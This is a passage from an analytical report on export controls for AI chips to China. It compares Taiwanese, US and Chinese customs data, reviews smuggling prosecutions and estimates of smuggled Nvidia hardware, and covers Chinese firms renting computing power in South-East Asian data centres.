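The totals differ by about 3%, but the figures for individual codes differ far more. Under 8471.80, the United States recorded $23.9 billion less than Taiwan reported sending, a 73% shortfall. American officials had classified most of that missing hardware as servers or parts. Single months are also unreliable, partly because some goods leave at the end of one month and arrive in the next. In February 2025 Taiwan reported sending $7.3 billion under the three codes and the United States reported receiving $5.3 billion, while in January the American figure was higher than Taiwan's.

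Even the 3% gap comes to $2.1 billion, enough to buy about 70,000 chips at $30,000 each. Smuggling on that scale would be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between the figures of two careful customs offices.

On other routes the gaps are larger and have more causes. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that in 2025 China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded as arriving, and discusses tariff fraud as one reason. An analysis of Chinese trade by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, concluded that such comparisons alone cannot distinguish between the possible explanations for a gap. It excluded Hong Kong from its panel of trading partners because re-exports dominate trade there.

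### Malaysia in the spring of 2025

Most public analyses of AI hardware flows use only Taiwan's side of the trade data. The best-known one began with a post on X by an account called kakashiii111, which added up Taiwan's reported GPU shipments to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that these shipments totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua gives the figures for January, February and March as $1.12 billion, $0.63 billion and $1.96 billion.

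Other outlets reported different figures from Taiwanese data. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* reports $3.4 billion of "AI chips and other processors" for March and April together, compared with $4.7 billion in the GPU series. For March alone, Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware reports $1.87 billion of computers, up 366% from a year earlier, and TrendForce reports $2.40 billion of "computer systems". The differences probably come from the choice of customs codes. All the series rise steeply, so the surge is real, but none of these figures measures the value of Nvidia chips that Malaysia received.

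The timing is consistent with a rush to beat the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, a date mentioned in Shilov's article, which credits the researcher Lennart Heim with spotting the jump. Malaysia was not among the 18 favoured partners, so buyers there had good reason to take delivery by April. But if the rush were the whole explanation, shipments should have slumped after BIS dropped the rule. Taiwan's exports of all goods to the ASEAN countries of South-East Asia were still 31.5% higher in November 2025 than a year before, according to Hsu (2025), in *Exports soar 56％ year-on-year to an all-time high*. In January and February 2026 they were 47.5% higher, at $23.6 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026). These totals include much besides servers, so they weaken the explanation without ruling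 it out.

Many journalists suspected that the hardware was being sent on to China, and in March 2025 the American government asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Taiwan's export data cannot confirm or rule this out, because they record only the first stage of the journey. Malaysia was also building data centres, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that nearly half of Johor's projected data-centre capacity in 2027 will include AI processors.

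At about $300,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $6.45 billion buys roughly 21,500 servers. At ten kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 215 megawatts before cooling, about as much as one or two large data-centre campuses. Malaysia could have absorbed that much over a year or so, so a large diversion isn't needed to explain the figures, though they don't rule one out. Chinese tenants could also use the machines without moving them, which customs records would not show.

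Nvidia must have counted most of the hardware shipped to Malaysia under the American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies that ordered it. It assigned $4.37 billion of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers headquartered outside the United States, China and Taiwan. Over nearly the same twelve months, Taiwan reported sending $4.88 billion of GPUs to Malaysia alone. Taiwan's figure includes server builders' mark-ups and perhaps some chips from other firms, but Nvidia's figure also includes sales to customers from Japan, Europe, India and the Gulf states.

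The November 2026 remote-access rule, which requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries, will be another test. Taiwan had not published its November trade figures by 5 December.

### Taiwan, Mexico and the American market

The larger flow goes to the United States. Taiwan's exports of information and communications products rose 171% in a year to $28.4 billion in November 2025 (Hsu). Its finance ministry attributed the rise to demand for servers and graphics cards. Shipments of all goods to the United States that month rose 182% to $24.4 billion. ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026) puts Taiwan's total exports at $758.3 billion for the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

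China and Hong Kong took 24.3% of Taiwan's exports in the first two months of 2026, the lowest share in almost 25 years, according to Focus Taiwan. The growth rates imply a share of about 28% a year earlier. The value of exports to China and Hong Kong rose 25% to $28.1 billion, but the share fell because exports elsewhere grew faster. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell for the same reason in fiscal 2025.

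According to IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026), the United States imported $53.5 billion of servers from Taiwan and $46.9 billion from Mexico in the first seven months of 2026. Much of the Mexican hardware crosses two borders. In the GB300 ruling, Pegatron, a Taiwanese builder, brings finished compute trays from Taiwan to Mexico, fits them into racks with cooling, power and network equipment, and ships the racks to the United States. The trays and the racks both fall under 8471.50, so a world total for that code includes the same GPUs twice.

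The officials also ruled that work in Mexico did not change the trays enough to make the rack a Mexican product. For trade-remedy duties such as those on Chinese goods, its origin is Taiwan. If the importer also reports Taiwan as the origin for statistical purposes, the United States will record an import from Taiwan for the same rack that Mexico recorded as an export to the United States. Still, the amount of hardware that Taiwan and Mexico send to the United States is at least consistent with Nvidia's footnote on where its Taiwanese customers' chips end up.

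### China's imports before and after the H20 ban

The Federal Reserve's series for China and Hong Kong, which uses the same three codes, begins in 2022. Imports rose modestly around the October 2023 rule, from an average of $5.1 billion a month in the third quarter to $6.6 billion in October, then fell to $5.3 billion in November. They rose much more in 2025, from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March, a few weeks before Washington stopped H20 sales, and had fallen to $9.4 billion by July.

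De Soyres and colleagues think the early surge was probably stockpiling, and they discuss the later fall in the context of geopolitical tension and restrictions on high-tech exports. They date the fall to the second quarter, but the quarterly total only slipped from $36.0 billion to $34.9 billion, because April and May were still strong and the drop is clear only from June.

Nvidia's quarters end late in April and July, so the customs months line up closely with its accounts.

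| | February to April 2025 ($ billion) | May to July 2025 ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of China and Hong Kong under the three codes | 39.6 | 32.2 | −7.4 |
| Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China | 9.7 | 4.0 | −5.7 |

Both series fell by similar absolute amounts. The customs data, which Nvidia does not control, therefore support its account of the H20 ban's effect. The percentage declines are very different, 19% against 59%, because Nvidia's products are only part of what the three codes cover.

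The two sources diverge over a longer period. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies rose by $12.7 billion. Over the same months, imports under the three codes rose by $43.6 billion, more than three times as much. Some of the difference must be ordinary servers, other firms' chips and the parts that server builders add. Some may be double counting, if the economists added Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's without removing goods that enter both. Chinese factories also import boards to build into servers for export. Diverted chips could account for some of the difference too, but it can't be used to measure them because it has so many other possible sources.

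### Why the chip import total says little about AI

Newspapers often quote China's imports of integrated circuits, which Chinese customs publishes every month. These came to about $416 billion in 2022, $349 billion in 2023 and $386 billion in 2024. The fall in 2023 came in the first full year of the controls, but memory prices had also slumped worldwide, so it isn't clear evidence that the controls reduced imports.

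This total covers heading 8542, which is for bare chips. Nvidia's boards and servers are classified under the customs codes for computers, so the total excludes most of the hardware that the controls target. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* describes the same split in American tariffs, where the duty on AI chips and the older duties on Chinese semiconductors share no codes. China could therefore lose its entire supply of H20s with no visible drop in the chip imports recorded under heading 8542.

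Prices distort the total further. In the first nine months of 2026, China's chip imports rose 56.6% in value, according to *Çin’in çip ihracatında dikkat çeken artış!* (2026), a summary of the customs data in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. The summary gives quantities only for exports. In September China exported 32.7 billion chips, 1% more than a year earlier, for $45 billion, 136% more. The average price thus rose from about $0.59 to $1.38 per chip. City News Service's *September Surge* (2026) reports that people in the industry attribute most of the growth to memory prices.

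South Korean data have the same weakness, which matters because Korea makes most of the world's HBM. The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) reports that Korea's chip exports rose 265% in a year to $63 billion in November 2026, and that its exports of all goods to China rose 154%. Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that the Korean ministry publishes no separate value for HBM and does not split the growth between price and volume. The increases therefore don't show that Korea shipped more restricted memory to China, since much higher prices for ordinary memory could have produced the same rise.

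### Re-exports, free zones and false declarations

Hong Kong exported $753.6 billion of goods in 2025, more than Taiwan's $640 billion (Lu and Huang, 2026, *Taiwan ranks 12th globally in exports in 2025, best in 32 years*). Hong Kong has few factories, so nearly all of these goods came from elsewhere. When a table of AI exporters lists Hong Kong near the top, its Hong Kong figure is mostly Chinese and Taiwanese products counted a second time. Hong Kong's trade statistics exclude cargo that only changes ships there under a single bill of lading, and many countries treat goods in free-trade zones as not yet imported. A server can therefore spend weeks in a port without appearing in the host country's statistics.

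Large stocks should still appear in customs data if their owners import them normally. The H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong storage would be worth nearly as much as China and Hong Kong's combined imports under the three codes in March 2025, the peak month. Hong Kong's import tables for the autumn of 2026 would be a good check on that report, unless the chips are declared as in transit.

Some researchers search individual shipment records instead of relying on national totals. Some countries' customs data include these records, with company names and product descriptions. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth a total of $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies through two other Asian countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia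 between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Shipment records are better evidence than national totals because they can be used to identify the restricted chip, the sender and the recipient.

The C4ADS total of $13.4 million is also tiny, equal to fewer than 450 chips at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and press investigations, gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 H100s smuggled through 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. If a smuggler declares an AI server as an ordinary computer or gives a false destination, the record looks normal in the customs data at both ends of the route.

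## Smuggled chips: court cases, seizures and estimates

Customs data seldom identify smuggled chips, so most evidence of diversion comes from criminal investigations and reporters' interviews with sellers in China. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. Singapore and Taiwan have also brought charges.

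| Case | Goods in the charges | Part that allegedly reached China | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York) | $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million | Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is at large |
| Lui (Los Angeles) | Over $300 million of servers | All of it | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan (Houston) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | 1,776 H100s | Hsu has pleaded guilty, Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty |
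| Wei, Woon, Li and Lim (Singapore) | $390 million of server deals | Not stated | Wei has pleaded not guilty |
| Nine people (Keelung, Taiwan) | 130 servers with B300 chips | 74 servers | Indicted on 24 August 2026 |

### The American cases

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office; and the broker Ting-Wei Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, received them from Supermicro through Taiwan, and forwarded them to China under false papers. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a figure for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers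 went there.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn of 2026, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Under the plea agreement, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will pass sentence in September 2027. The judge postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena, according to Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date.

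Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. An inquiry led by its directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company dismissed some sales and support staff. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to the Chinese internet company Alibaba through a firm in Thailand. Alibaba denies receiving them.

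The Los Angeles case concerns Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company called Earthmade. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), Lui smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. The stated customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, which exporters could ship to without a licence at the time, and freight companies there sent the servers on. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. That is close to the ordinary price, so if the charges are true, Lui's profit came from the buyers in China.

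The Houston case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, shows that the value of the chips in the charges can far exceed the value of those that reached China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s reached China, worth about $53 million at $30,000 each. Hsu received over $50 million by bank transfer from China.

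Two other men in the Houston case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, deny the charges. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and The Wire China notes that the Justice Department announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over White House papers on that decision and indicated that a refusal would warrant dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge withdrew the order within weeks and delayed the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports. Trump's decision did not legalise the earlier shipments, since every H200 sale to China still needs a licence.

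### Singapore and Taiwan

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud against the server makers Dell and Supermicro, accusing them of lying about where the servers would end up. The transactions totaled $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). The case followed an American inquiry into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries, according to Singapore Law Watch. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that the servers went on to Malaysia and that a minister said they may contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have to prove a lie about the buyer, so they can win without showing that any chip reached China.

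In July 2026 Singapore authorities brought additional charges against the four defendants and charged four companies, and the police seized or froze more than S$56 million of assets (Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026)). One house accounts for almost all of that amount, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. In November the Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating Supermicro and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

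The Taiwanese case involves newer chips. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung accuse managers at Taiwanese firms and local branches of international companies of selling Supermicro servers to buyers in China. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports nine defendants, including Nvidia staff. The 74 servers that got through held eight chips each, or 592 B300s in total, with about the computing power of 2,000 H100s.

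Authorities have recovered much less than the value of the chips they have charged people with smuggling. The Houston seizures came to just over $50 million, including cash. Authorities cannot recover chips that reach China, because Chinese law does not prohibit their sale.

### What Nvidia has said

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Several news organisations had already described large smuggling deals, and New York prosecutors would later allege that $510 million of servers had gone to China in the weeks around his remark. That December, a spokesperson called the export system "rigorous and comprehensive" and said Nvidia would work to prevent second-hand smuggling, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of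 smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* reports that, after the New York charges, Nvidia argued that diverted servers do not last because it gives them no support or updates, which does not address how many servers were diverted.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". It was the first time he had said so in public, according to NextShark's *Jensen Huang says for first time Nvidia chips get smuggled to China* (2026), citing NPR. He had first suspected diversion "around 2025", IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted chips, and that the smuggling happened far down a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*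 (2026). He did not estimate how many chips had been smuggled.

Senators did not accept this. Elizabeth Warren said Huang had denied smuggling when it was already front-page news (Hendrix), and the Republican Pete Ricketts said he did not believe "a single word" (Hürriyet Daily News). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to two House committees the day before. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, and the Republican Brian Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

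The New York case partly supports Huang, because the alleged deception targeted Supermicro's compliance team rather than Nvidia's, and prosecutors have not charged Nvidia. His defence is weaker for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation, which bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Huang said that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The defence would also be weaker if the charges in the indictment of Nvidia staff in Taiwan are proven, because the company's own employees would have been involved.

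Several proposals would let officials find out where chips are without relying on the seller's paperwork. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested requiring owners outside the United States to prove periodically, through software, that their chips are not in China. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require a feature of this kind. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia would deploy its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

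### From known cases to a total

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, judged in an early report, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, that smuggling was limited but might grow. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 dated that growth to early 2024. By mid-2024, reporters at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

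CNAS made the first widely quoted estimate of the total number of smuggled chips. It drew on reports from six news outlets and its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied about 100,000 H100s in all, though CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". CNAS then modelled two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and one through real cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass some chips on. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

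Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, which covers 2024 and 2025, is the most detailed. Its researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways, first from the chips that leave legal channels and then from the chips on sale in China. Both estimates used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the spread of the totals.

The estimate of chips leaving legal channels follows a simple formula:

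smuggled = A × r ÷ d

Here A is the computing power in all known allegations, r is the share of it that reached China, and d is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's list of allegations totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). The New York case accounts for 141,000 of these. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, because reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could locate only about 86,000. The remaining cases, including Singapore and Houston, total about 30,000.

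Few smuggling allegations state a number of chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate it from the dollar value. Prices in China are often 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. A broker quoted by The Information sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. When the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of chips had entered China during the H20 ban, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 24,000 chips, at $42,000 each. At a manufacturer's price of $30,000, the estimate would be about 33,000. The mix of models affects the estimates even more, since Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

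The next step is to discount the allegations. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers in the New York case reached China, allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and takes about a fifth off the total for inaccurate reports. If three-quarters of the New York servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived, about 153,000 H100-equivalents remain. Dividing by d then gives very different totals:

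- If 80% of smuggling has come to light, the total is about 190,000.
- If 25% has, which is Epoch AI's middle value, the total is about 610,000.
- If 10% has, the total is about 1.5 million.

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range. The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about a third). It gives the upper end of the rate as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

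Using one detection rate for every case may also push the estimate up. Two suspected schemes make up almost nine-tenths of the allegations. If investigators are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a suitcase of graphics cards, they have probably found more than a quarter of the volume. But some investigations stay secret for a long time. In the New York case, officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before it became public.

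Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips sold in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 sellers in 2024, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100. Epoch AI uses 38 to 150 sellers for that year and, following CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The lowest values give under 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. This range is wide mainly because the number of chips per seller is much less certain than the number of sellers. Epoch AI then raised the total by about a fifth, because some Chinese companies arrange their own deliveries. The result was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

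Epoch AI averaged the two simulations and got 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers gave the lower figure more weight, but the average is closer to the higher one because long upper tails in both distributions pull it up.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on some of the same brokers' deals. The published totals are not independent either. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by projecting CNAS's figure forward, and Epoch AI took its sellers' volumes from CNAS. The low end of the range is better supported because it is close to the sum of known allegations, but even that sum depends on what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

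### Smuggled chips beside legal ones

Epoch AI estimates that China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the April 2025 ban. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of these in the quarter to April 2025, which leaves about $13.4 billion, or 164,000 H100-equivalents, for the period before. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 159,000 H100-equivalents, about the same computing power as those earlier legal H20 sales.

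Legal H20 sales in 2025 were worth about 56,000 H100-equivalents, and AMD's MI308 would add some 16,000 if it cost the same per unit of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling that year is 480,000, almost seven times the legal total. The bottom of its range, 189,000, is more than twice the legal total. H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for running models, but smuggling probably overtook legal sales as China's main source of American AI chips in 2025.

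Together, these figures imply that the American computing power reaching China rose by about 70% between 2024 and 2025, from 323,000 H100-equivalents to 552,000, while Nvidia's reported revenue from China fell by a fifth. The rise would probably have been larger without controls. Smuggled chips also cost more than legally bought ones.

### Where smuggled chips appear in the accounts

Smuggled chips are almost always first sold in an ordinary sale to a company outside China. In the New York case, Nvidia's revenue counts as American because its direct customer was Supermicro. Supermicro would have recorded its own sale under the South-East Asian buyer's country. Nvidia's accounts can therefore be correct even though their China figure excludes all of this hardware.

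Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. To roughly correct for smuggling, the table adds $30,000 per smuggled chip to Nvidia's reported China revenue. It matches the 2024 and 2025 estimates to Nvidia's fiscal 2025 and 2026, which cover nearly the same periods.

| Smuggled chips included | Fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | Fiscal 2026 ($ billion) | Change | China share |
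|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | 25.0 | 19.7 | −21% | 19.2% to 9.1% |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 27.0 | 23.0 | −15% | 20.7% to 10.6% |
| Median | 30.1 | 28.1 | −7% | 23.1% to 13.0% |
| High end | 38.2 | 42.2 | +10% | 29.3% to 19.5% |

China's share fell by about ten points in every row, but revenue from Chinese demand barely fell at the median and grew at the high end. So some of the chips Nvidia could no longer sell in China probably reached Chinese buyers anyway, with the revenue recorded under another country.

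## Chinese firms using American chips in data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use American chips that it could not buy at home by connecting over a network to a data centre in another country, so smuggling was not the only way to use them.

### What a Chinese company could own and what it could rent

Chinese companies could lawfully buy advanced chips for sites abroad until November 2023, when BIS extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. After that, they could keep the chips they had already installed and, until April 2025, add H20s. They could also own the building, the power supply and the ordinary servers. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Alibaba's cloud business has six data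 centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to licence records that a House committee released in November 2026. BIS returned all the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $28 billion to $34 billion, more than Nvidia has earned from China in any year.

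BIS did not treat computing time as an export, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips that exporters were barred from selling to it. Noah Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that many of these customers signed contracts for five to seven years. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States, and still can. Tan thinks they mostly preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies can monitor data centres more easily in the United States.

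Some data centres were legally doubtful, because BIS now reads its 2023 rule as covering those that a Chinese company mostly used remotely. WilmerHale reports that this means using more than half of the computing power. By that reading, a Malaysian operator could legally serve twenty tenants but not run a data centre for ByteDance alone. Operators had little reason to know this before November 2026.

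### Contracts and sites

Chinese companies seldom disclose what they rent, so most of the known contracts come from reporters.

| Chinese tenant | Operator | Chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | In use by November 2025 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion | Agreed in December 2025 |
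| Tencent | Oracle | 100,000 chips for five years | Oracle cancelled in November 2026 |
| ByteDance | A cloud company in Malaysia | B200s | Reported in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, an affiliate of Megaspeed | Nvidia chips, number unknown | Reported in November 2026 |

Tan describes the first two cases, and ChinaTalk describes the Oracle lease. The remote-access rule has a limit of about 334 B200s. INF Tech was using roughly seven times that many chips, and Tencent's Japanese contract covers about 45 times the limit.

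ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the largest tenant. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle and Google. The table's entry for the Malaysian contract is based on a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, and that such work had been moving offshore since Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

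Sources disagree about how much of ByteDance's computing capacity abroad runs AI. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times, in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), that the company leases about 90% of computing capacity in Johor. DayOne, a Singapore company with two of Johor's largest sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. A source familiar with DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok accounts for less than 40% of the capacity DayOne's customers have booked, and that it uses ordinary processors there instead of AI chips. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of revenue and the second a share of bookings, many of them for future capacity. The source also said that four of DayOne's five largest customers are not Asian, and named Oracle. This doesn't rule out Chinese use of that capacity, because Oracle has rented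 to Chinese companies.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling, which it denies, illustrates how renting chips can overlap with diverting them. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. ChinaTalk reports that it has bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts from the operator Bridge in Malaysia, enough for some 50,000 H100s. The New York Times found that its affiliate Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor site of the Malaysian company YTL, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL denies helping to move chips to China and says it leases space to its customers in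 line with American rules.

The sale to Megaspeed looks the same whether its chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them remotely from China under a rental, which was lawful or at least arguably so, or the chips were smuggled into China. American officials began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies until 24 November 2026.

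### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies has a count. The published estimates are in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Chips rented by Chinese companies | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | Over a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | 24% |
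| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027, before the rule | 2.8 million | 31% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in large clusters | About a fifth |

Public information is too limited to give a precise figure for how much American computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the total of the contracts that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American AI developers use. The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rented everything left.

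In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected three-quarters of the rented capacity to be in South-East Asia. Its percentages come from UA.News, and the chip numbers come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis forecast slower growth than the Institute for Progress, with overseas leasing by China's big internet companies doubling by 2029 to nearly four gigawatts. Computing power would grow faster than that, because newer chips do more with each watt.

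ChinaTalk estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that rented chips provided over a third of China's computing power. Its November estimate was a fifth. The estimated number of rented chips did not fall, but the newer model includes more computing power inside China. The lower share understates how useful renting is for training, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third when it counts only the clusters that could train the most advanced models.

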